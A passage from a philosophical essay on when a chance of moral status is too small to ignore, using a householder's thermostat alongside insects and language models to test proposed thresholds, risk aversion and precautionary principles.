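| 10 independent groups of 100 kinds | 1% |
| All share the same answer | 0.1% |

In every row, the expected number of kinds that matter is one. In the last row, though, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 1,000 kinds matter, and otherwise none of them do.

Clatterbuck discusses a donor, Shane, who has the same problem with animals. Shane thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that shrimp are sentient, and he doesn't want to waste his money. He considers dividing it among shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, each with the same chance of being sentient, in the hope that at least one gift does some good. He adds the five chances together and concludes that he has a 0.5 chance of success. If the chances were independent, the correct figure would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

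But Clatterbuck doubts that they are independent. If sentience evolved separately in different lineages, one species may have it while another lacks it. If it evolved rarely and descendants tend to keep it, it is more likely that either all these invertebrates are sentient or none are. Spreading the money then does little to improve Shane's chance of helping anyone.

Someone who wants to ignore many kinds of thing needs a stricter threshold when their chances of moral status are more independent. Suppose she wants at most a one per cent chance of overlooking any kind that matters. If there are 1,000 kinds and their chances are independent, she can allow each a chance of about one in 100,000. If either all of them matter or none do, she can allow one in 100. She therefore has to judge how far the same theories of consciousness apply to the kinds, as well as count them.

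### Three kinds of risk aversion

Risk aversion does not always favour helping the more numerous animals. Clatterbuck compares spending the same money on 100 million farmed shrimp, raising the value of each life from −0.01 to 0, with spending it on 1,000 people, raising the value of each life from 10 to 50. She assumes that the people are certainly sentient and that there is a 0.1 chance that shrimp are, which is on the low side of reasonable estimates.

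If shrimp are sentient, helping them adds a million units of value, so at a 0.1 chance of sentience the expected gain is 100,000. Helping the people adds 40,000 units for certain. Expected value therefore favours the shrimp, and would do so at any chance of sentience above 0.04. Giving human welfare slightly more than two and a half times as much weight would reverse this, but Clatterbuck thinks such weights are arbitrary and hard to justify if the experiences are the same. She looks instead at three kinds of risk aversion.

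Some people mainly want to avoid the worst outcome, in which shrimp suffer in vast numbers and nobody helps them. Clatterbuck represents this preference by squaring the probability of the better outcome, in which shrimp feel nothing. Its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.81, so the weight of the worst outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.19. Helping the shrimp is then worth 190,000 units more than doing nothing.

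Other people mainly want to avoid achieving nothing. Clatterbuck imagines Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving insect farms, although she thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that the insects are sentient. A critic could object that Jane is almost certainly wasting the money. To represent this aversion to achieving nothing, Clatterbuck squares the chance that the gift makes a difference. For shrimp, a chance of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so helping them is worth only 10,000 units.

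| Attitude to risk | Value of helping the shrimp | Value of helping the people |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Avoiding the worst outcome | 190,000 | 40,000 |
| Avoiding making no difference | 10,000 | 40,000 |

A third attitude is a reluctance to act on probabilities for which there is little evidence. Clatterbuck has no formula for this, but thinks it favours helping humans and other large animals, or paying for research into whether shrimp are sentient. It would also give people a reason not to prioritise rocks, which are so numerous that even a slight credence in panpsychism might otherwise justify doing so.

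These results depend on the numbers assumed. The second kind of aversion favours people over shrimp only if the chance that shrimp are sentient is below 0.2, and Rethink Priorities' own average estimate is 0.426. Clatterbuck also considers a project that would raise the lives of a million chickens from −1 to 1. With a 0.9 chance that chickens are sentient, it beats the other two projects on expected value and on both formulas. Chickens are both numerous and likely to be sentient, so aversion to making no difference doesn't always favour humans. Buhler cites Clatterbuck and Fischer's *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024) for an argument that aversion to risk or ambiguity may decisively undermine the case for putting simpler animals first.

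The two formulas differ even more for thermostats. Suppose a precaution would spare each of ten billion thermostats one unit of suffering, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they can suffer. The precaution's expected value is 10,000 units. A person who wants to avoid the worst outcome values it at about 20,000. A person who wants to avoid making no difference squares the one in a million to get one in a trillion, and so values it at 0.01 units. She would spend almost nothing on it, even without a threshold below which she ignores the risk.

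Many philosophers criticise this second attitude. Greaves and colleagues, whom Clatterbuck cites, object that someone who wants to be the cause of good things cares partly about herself rather than about how the world goes. Clatterbuck replies that a bystander could also object to Jane's gift. Of 1,000 ways the future might go, the gift improves only about ten, and a person may reasonably care how many futures improve as well as how much better they become. This is a fair defence of giving some weight to the chance of success, but it doesn't show that squaring the probability gives the right weight. Clatterbuck uses squaring only as an example.

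### When numbers do not add up

All these calculations assume that harms to different individuals add up, and some philosophers deny this. Knutsson cites John Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or fifty. Tom Regan imagines a lifeboat in which four people and a dog will all die unless one of them leaves it. He thinks it would be right to throw the dog overboard, or even a million dogs, to save the four people.

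If numbers don't count, ten billion thermostats give us no stronger reason for a precaution than one does. But Knutsson points out that some views on which numbers don't count could require extreme caution. If violating a right is infinitely bad, violating more rights may be no worse than violating one. If insects had such rights, even the slightest chance of violating one might rule out nearly everything people do, including growing crops.

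Other philosophers accept that numbers matter but hold that no number of minor harms can be as bad as one severe harm. Knutsson's example is everyone on Earth bumping a foot and feeling a brief, mild pain. Few people would call this a disaster or think it as bad as one person being tortured. If a thermostat's worst possible experience is like a bumped foot, the pain of ten billion thermostats might never outweigh one person's severe injury, even if we were certain that they felt it.

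Alastair Norcross replies that enough minor harms can outweigh a severe one. A chain of comparisons like the devil's trades makes his view hard to avoid. A slightly milder pain for ten times as many people seems worse than the original pain, and repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that enough bumped feet are worse than torture. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has the same awkward options as the man trading with the devil.

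Knutsson also questions whether harms to small animals are minor. An insect that cannot remember being free of pain or look forward to its end might be in a worse state than a person with the same injury. Nobody knows whether this is true of insects, let alone thermostats, so someone who refuses to add up minor harms still needs a reason to think that harm to a thermostat would be minor.

She also has to treat the cost of precautions the same way. Suppose a gentler way to dispose of thermostats costs a penny per device, or £100 million for all ten billion. If she refuses to add up ten billion possible bumps because each is trivial, she can't object to the £100 million when ten billion householders each lose only a penny. The total would matter if somebody could spend it to prevent severe harm, for example by paying for a hospital. Otherwise she has to compare one householder's penny with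 a one-in-a-million chance of hurting one thermostat, however many thermostats there are.

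## Thresholds proposed for moral status, and what crossing them requires

Regulators set thresholds for harms to people, whose moral status nobody doubts. Some philosophers have proposed thresholds for how likely it must be that a being matters morally before anyone has to take it into account. Most give a number, but Jonathan Birch describes his in words.

### One in a thousand

Sebo and Long argue that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. They compare this to other risks. Driving drunk is usually wrong because it might cause an accident, even if the driver will probably get home safely. Physicists should not normally build a particle collider that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a black hole that swallows the planet. There may be exceptions, such as a parent who can save a dying child only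 by driving drunk to the hospital, but even that parent has to consider the risk. Sebo and Long argue that a being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious also has a non-negligible chance of being something people can harm, so people have to consider it for the same reason.

The drunk-driving argument is persuasive about what to do with a one-in-a-thousand credence that something has moral status, but it doesn't show how anyone could justify that credence. Accident records show roughly how often drunk drivers crash, whereas the probability for a thermostat or a language model has to come from theories of consciousness.

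Sebo and Long chose a threshold of one in a thousand to be generous to their opponents, since the highest in Monton's catalogue is one in ten thousand. They find one in ten thousand more plausible. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a higher threshold of 1 per cent as "relatively incautious" and contrasts it with the view that any chance above zero counts, without endorsing either.

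Long and colleagues consider a sceptic who gives each of three steps towards AI moral status a one-in-four chance, for an overall probability of about 2 per cent. Their own illustrative figure is 22.5 per cent. They say that 2 per cent would still be a non-negligible risk, more like the chance of another pandemic soon than the chance of an alien invasion. They allow that people could debate whether to ignore a probability of one in a hundred million. They do not say where the debate should begin in the millionfold range between one in a hundred and one in a hundred million.

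These writers had animals and AI systems in mind, but the householder's thermostat also meets their thresholds. His illustrative credence that it is conscious was 0.02, which equals the 2 per cent that Long and colleagues call non-negligible and is twenty times Sebo and Long's threshold of one in a thousand. To get below that threshold, he would have to reduce the combined contribution of panpsychism and the other two favourable theories to less than a twentieth of his original figure.

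He could object that he should be asking about sentience, for which his figure was only 0.001. Sebo and Long use consciousness as a stand-in for moral status partly because they think the step from no experience to experience is much harder than the step from experience to good or bad experience. That may be true of advanced AI systems, but it seems wrong for thermostats, because the theories on which a thermostat is conscious require little for consciousness and explain little about where good and bad feelings come from. But 0.001 still meets the one-in-a-thousand threshold, so the thermostat would qualify anyway.

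### A realistic possibility

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) quote the definition of a "sentience candidate" from Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. It must also be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the being and to design precautions. On Birch's view, anyone who risks making a candidate suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate is reckless or negligent.

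A being can fail this test even if it may well be sentient, because people must be able to design precautions for it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of an omnipotent God, who would not be a candidate because we have little idea what could harm God. A thermostat fails for the same reason. Birch treats panpsychism as a view that reasonable people can hold, but a householder can't tell from it whether his thermostat is better off plugged in or unplugged. Under Birch's test, he doesn't need to settle whether his credence in the thermostat's sentience should be 0.02 or 0.0002.

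A critic could say that this repeats a fault of the non-detectability view, which excludes beings because they are hard to study. Birch partly avoids the problem by adding a category, "investigation priorities", for animals that don't qualify as candidates but deserve more research. He counts all adult insects as candidates, and insect larvae, spiders and nematodes as investigation priorities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates.

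Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also complain that it is unclear what makes a possibility realistic. Birch excludes plants even from the investigation priorities because he considers the theories supporting plant sentience speculative, yet some scientists think they have evidence that plants and bacteria are sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain are not speculative too. Birch uses similar reasoning to accept adult insects, which have a brain region called the central complex, and to exclude larvae, whose central complex is not fully developed. Some leading theories instead connect consciousness with links across the whole brain. Birch calls his decision here a judgement call.

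Evidence from behaviour raises a similar difficulty. Birch gives most weight to signs that an animal compares risks with opportunities. Hermit crabs, for example, trade off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. But a chess program also weighs losing a bishop against better control of the board, and a smart thermostat balances warmth against the price of electricity, both presumably without feeling anything.

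Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that Birch could use a survey to decide what is realistic. A species might be a candidate if more than 20 per cent of academics in the relevant fields have a credence above 20 per cent that it is sentient. This would make the test easier to apply, but it brings back the problems of using a specific number. A species would pass if just over a fifth of the academics had a credence of just over 20 per cent and the rest had a credence of zero, for an average of about 4 per cent, but it would fail if every academic had a credence of 19 per cent.

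### Asking about valence first

All these proposals require someone to judge how likely a being is to be conscious or sentient. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, doubts that anyone can do this for AI well enough to use a threshold. People disagree so much about which signs of consciousness apply to a machine that any estimate has a wide margin of error, which may extend well above and below the threshold.

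McClelland suggests asking whether the system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. His example is sharks, which see in only one colour channel and so cannot represent colours. We can therefore be confident that they do not experience colour, even if we have no idea whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI system without any states that would feel good or bad is not sentient, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland assumes that only sentient beings have moral status, so nobody would need to take precautions for such a system.

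If a system probably does have such states, however, developers face the original problem again. They could treat every such system as sentient, but they might then waste precautions on a very large number of machines. Or they could ask how likely the system is to be conscious, which is the question McClelland wanted to avoid. He concludes that his proposal does not rescue the precautionary approach. He thinks it better supports not building AI systems with these states at all, and he leaves it to critics to show that progress in AI depends on such states.

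McClelland's policy depends heavily on a theory of valence. If any departure from a target counts as a state that would feel bad, a thermostat in a cold room has such a state, and the policy would require manufacturers to stop making thermostats. The thermostat has no such state if valence requires a body or some way of evaluating what happens to it. McClelland thinks research can gradually settle questions of this kind, whereas consciousness resists scientific explanation. This may be too optimistic. To find out which states would feel bad in a machine, researchers need to know what makes conscious states feel bad in animals, and that may be partly a question about consciousness.

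Researchers have begun to look for such states in language models. McClelland cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who report "functional emotions" in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and distinguish these from felt emotions. Ensign, Sleight and Fish studied when language models choose to leave a conversation, and found patterns in the kinds of conversation they avoid. But a model may have learned these responses from human writing, or may be playing a character whose preferences it does not share.

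### A thermostat, an insect and a language model

The householder can use the same theories to compare his thermostat with other things. He gave a credence of 0.5 to the view that consciousness requires life. If he thinks adult insects have a 30 per cent chance of being conscious on that view, their overall probability of being conscious is at least 0.15. He gave a credence of 0.4 to the view that consciousness requires complex processing. If he thinks a current language model has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious on that view, its overall probability is at least 0.04. These figures are again only illustrations.

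| | Thermostat | Adult insect | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder's credence that it is conscious | about 0.02 | at least 0.15 | at least 0.04 |
| Thresholds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | Above both | Above both | Above both |
| Birch's test | Not a candidate | Candidate | Candidate if it has the right computational features |
| McClelland's question about valence | Depends on the theory of valence | Probably has states that would feel bad | Researchers disagree about how to tell |

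Neither threshold separates the three cases. If the householder estimated the probability of sentience rather than consciousness, a threshold of 1 in 100 could exclude the thermostat, but the thermostat would still just reach Sebo and Long's threshold. Nearly all of the thermostat's probability comes from theories that the householder thinks are probably false, while much of the insect's comes from the theory he finds most likely.

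Birch's test distinguishes the thermostat from the insect more clearly, because biologists have evidence about what might harm an insect. The entomologist Vincent Wigglesworth, whom Knutsson quotes, was sure that insects can feel pain and thought high temperatures were the clearest example of something that causes it. Someone who accepts that evidence can design a precaution, such as keeping insects away from heat.

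The language model is harder to classify. Birch would accept an AI system as a candidate if it had the features that certain theories connect with sentience. One of these is a global workspace, which collects information from different parts of a system and broadcasts it back to them. Long and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing AI systems already had some indicators of consciousness, but having some of them may not be enough. It is also unclear what would harm a language model. If its descriptions of distress reflect a character it is playing, a precaution based on them might not prevent any harm.

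### Consideration is not equal weight

Crossing the threshold does not make a being as important as a person. Sebo and Long stress that people can treat a being as having moral status without claiming that it does or deciding how much it counts. People must still ask whether their actions have a non-negligible chance of harming it.

The householder may still be able to ignore the answer after asking the question. Under a threshold of one in a thousand (0.001), he could ignore even his illustrative figure of 0.0003 for everything he does to the thermostat over its lifetime.

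Someone who can't ignore the chance of harm needs to know how much weight to give it. Sebo and Long distinguish two methods. Under the precautionary principle, as they describe it, he assumes the harm will happen and asks whether the benefits outweigh it. Under the expected value principle, he multiplies the harm by its probability. The position of the threshold matters much more under the precautionary principle. Suppose he would pay £1,000 to prevent some harm if it were certain, and his threshold is one in a thousand. If the chance is 1 in 1,001, he pays nothing under either method. If it is 1 in 999, he pays about £1 under the expected value principle, but up to £1,000 under the precautionary principle.

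Sebo and Long also let the weight of a being's interests depend on how much welfare it could have. If a thermostat has a 0.001 chance of being sentient, and could have at most a ten-thousandth as much welfare as a person, its interests get at most a ten-millionth of the weight of a person's. Someone who would pay £1,000 to spare a person from harm would then pay at most a hundredth of a penny to spare the thermostat from the nearest equivalent harm.

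It is less clear how Birch would weigh these risks. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that a distinctively precautionary approach must sometimes accept a lower expected value, such as by giving up 10 units to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, an expected loss of only 5. Birch's book opens with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and kept a breathing tube in her for months without sedation. Expected value alone is enough to show that the doctors were wrong, since sedation would have been a small burden compared with even a small chance of such suffering. The case therefore doesn't show that people should be more cautious than expected value justifies.

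Long and colleagues think some AI systems have a realistic chance of mattering morally soon, but they ask little of the companies developing them. They recommend that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating the systems appropriately. They do not recommend costly steps at this stage, such as committing to halt development if a system crosses a given threshold.

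### Mistakes in both directions

A low threshold will include many things that feel nothing. The most obvious risk is that people neglect beings that can suffer in order to protect things that can't. Another risk, specific to AI, is that protecting the systems may mean controlling them less, when protecting people from them may require tighter control.

Sebo and Long reply that wrongly excluding a being may be more likely and more harmful than wrongly including one. People benefit from using animals, which gives them a motive to see animals as objects, and the same could happen with AI. They add that taking both mistakes seriously does not justify excluding every doubtful case. People can keep a threshold above zero, give less weight to less likely minds, look after their own needs, and look for policies that benefit everyone, such as developing AI more carefully, which might be good for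 both people and AI systems.

The history of how people have treated animals supports this reply less well for machines. People who eat chickens have a reason to deny that chickens suffer, but people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may have a reason to believe that it has feelings. Long and colleagues partly accept this difference. They think that wrongly excluding animals is often far worse than wrongly including them, but that either mistake could cause grave harm with AI, so people can't simply err on the side of caution.

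Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that there is a safe side to err on, even with insects. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Which choice is cautious depends on whether you worry more about killing a person for the sake of creatures that may feel nothing or about the suffering of ten million animals. To decide which mistake would be worse, you have to know how likely ants are to suffer and how much, which is what you were unsure about.

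John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and would have wanted good evidence of the harm. Birch instead places the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might hurt a sentience candidate. A householder who chooses to handle his thermostat gently does not restrict anyone else's freedom, but a law requiring everyone to do so would need better evidence than a credence of 0.001.

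### Do the principles demand more?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also think Birch and Sebo's principles, taken at face value, might require people to give up most of their priority over other beings. Birch asks only for proportionate precautions, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions qualify. These panels would presumably protect human interests. No panel would demolish London to save the insects that die there every year, but it is not clear from his principles why a panel shouldn't.

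To show the problem, they imagine giving each species seats on the panel in proportion to its numbers, its chance of sentience and its degree of sentience if it is sentient. If there are 10¹⁹ insects, each with a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of a person's sentience, together they count as much as 10¹² people and would get more than a hundred seats for every human seat.

Sebo's case is more extreme. He takes seriously the possibility that every being with moral status has an equal stake in life. If that is right and numbers count, a trolley driver who must hit either one human stranger or two ants should apparently hit the stranger. Sebo writes that he shouldn't devote his life to looking after the microbes in and on his body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his grounds for this unclear. One of these two critics is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its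 usual priority, while the other would rather reject or qualify any principle that implies this.

Much of this trouble comes from how people weigh and add up interests once a being crosses the threshold. Someone who gives an ant a tiny fraction of a person's weight can justify saving the stranger from the trolley, but 10¹⁹ insects may still outweigh humanity. Raising the threshold would avoid that result only if it excluded insects, and few people would call a 10 per cent chance of moral status negligible.

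Thermostats do not threaten human priority in the same way. On the householder's figures, each has at most a ten-millionth of a person's weight, so ten billion of them count for no more than 1,000 people. The figure of 1,000 averages a 99.9 per cent chance that they count for nothing and a 0.1 per cent chance that they count as much as a million people.

### The price of precaution

Knutsson asks whether the possibility that insects are sentient is a de minimis risk. He starts from the usual defence of thresholds, that considering every remote possibility would be too burdensome, and asks what counts as too burdensome. Someone who maximises expected utility should ignore insects when that gives the highest expected utility, while someone who values precaution should ignore them when that is compatible with being cautious. Knutsson concludes that in both cases the question becomes how much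 of a burden people should bear because insects might be sentient.

This makes it hard to use the de minimis idea as a first filter, because a householder who works out what he should be willing to pay for a thermostat's sake has already begun to weigh its interests. But Knutsson's answer fits how people treat small risks, since they often take a precaution when it is free and skip it when it is expensive.

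In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals with Uncertain Sentience*, Knutsson and Munthe (2017) use Munthe's term "the price of precaution" for the good that people give up when they take one precaution rather than another, which includes more than money. To justify spending £1,000 on insects, for example, one has to show both that the money might prevent suffering and that it wouldn't do more good if spent on fish, chickens or people. If insects feel nothing, the money doesn't help them and can no longer be used to help others.

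Precautions sometimes take very little effort. Jeffrey Lockwood, who taught insect anatomy and physiology, had his students anaesthetise insects with cold or carbon dioxide before any experiment that they would expect to hurt a mouse. This took a few extra minutes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that insects feel pain, as Horta supposed, a class that anaesthetises forty insects before dissecting them prevents an expected 0.4 painful dissections.

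Knutsson and Munthe point out that such a precaution requires little sacrifice partly because so much has already been decided. The class will take place anyway, so the teacher only has to choose whether to anaesthetise the insects before dissecting them. Similarly, someone who is going to buy a tie can choose between silk and a synthetic material. Replacing a lawn with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there is different, because the owner could spend the time and money in many other ways. The effects are also harder to predict. Even sparing insects that eat crops could lead to larger populations and more suffering overall.

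No obvious precaution for the thermostat corresponds to the anaesthetic. The householder should choose a gentler method of disposal if it costs no more, but nobody knows which method is gentler. He could pay for research on thermostats, but scientists would probably learn more if he spent the money on research on insects. A cheap precaution is easier to imagine for a language model. A developer could let the model end conversations that it tends to avoid, which might cost little if the software already allowed it. The developer would still not know whether this spared the model any harm.

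### From actions to character

Knutsson and Munthe think it is often too hard to say what people should do when a precaution is expensive. People would have to know the price, whether the animals are sentient, how much they can suffer, whether their numbers count, what the long-term effects would be, and how to compare the animals' suffering with other values. They therefore suggest asking what kind of person to be as well as how to act. They argue that a decent person notices that such animals may matter and is cautious about harming them.

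Knutsson writes that when he is out with a pushchair and sees a worm or a snail, he steers slightly to avoid it. He does not claim that a decent person would stop walking in forests, where she might step on many small animals without seeing them. She would consider the harm at some point in her life, but if she concluded that forest walks were permissible, she wouldn't have to think about it on every walk.

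A person can have this kind of character whatever she decides about lawns, crops or insecticides, so the approach avoids many of the difficulties in judging particular actions. It also gives her less guidance, since two equally attentive people could reach opposite conclusions about whether to use an insecticide. Knutsson and Munthe offer their approach as an addition to theories about actions, not a replacement.

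They also limit it to beings for which there are good enough reasons to suspect sentience. Insects meet this condition because scientists have found some evidence, though disputed, that they are sentient. People disagree about whether the evidence on current language models shows anything about feelings, so an attentive user might keep an open mind and follow the research. The householder has no comparable evidence about his thermostat. He can consider the question once, as the walker does about the forest, and need not reconsider it each time he turns down the heating.
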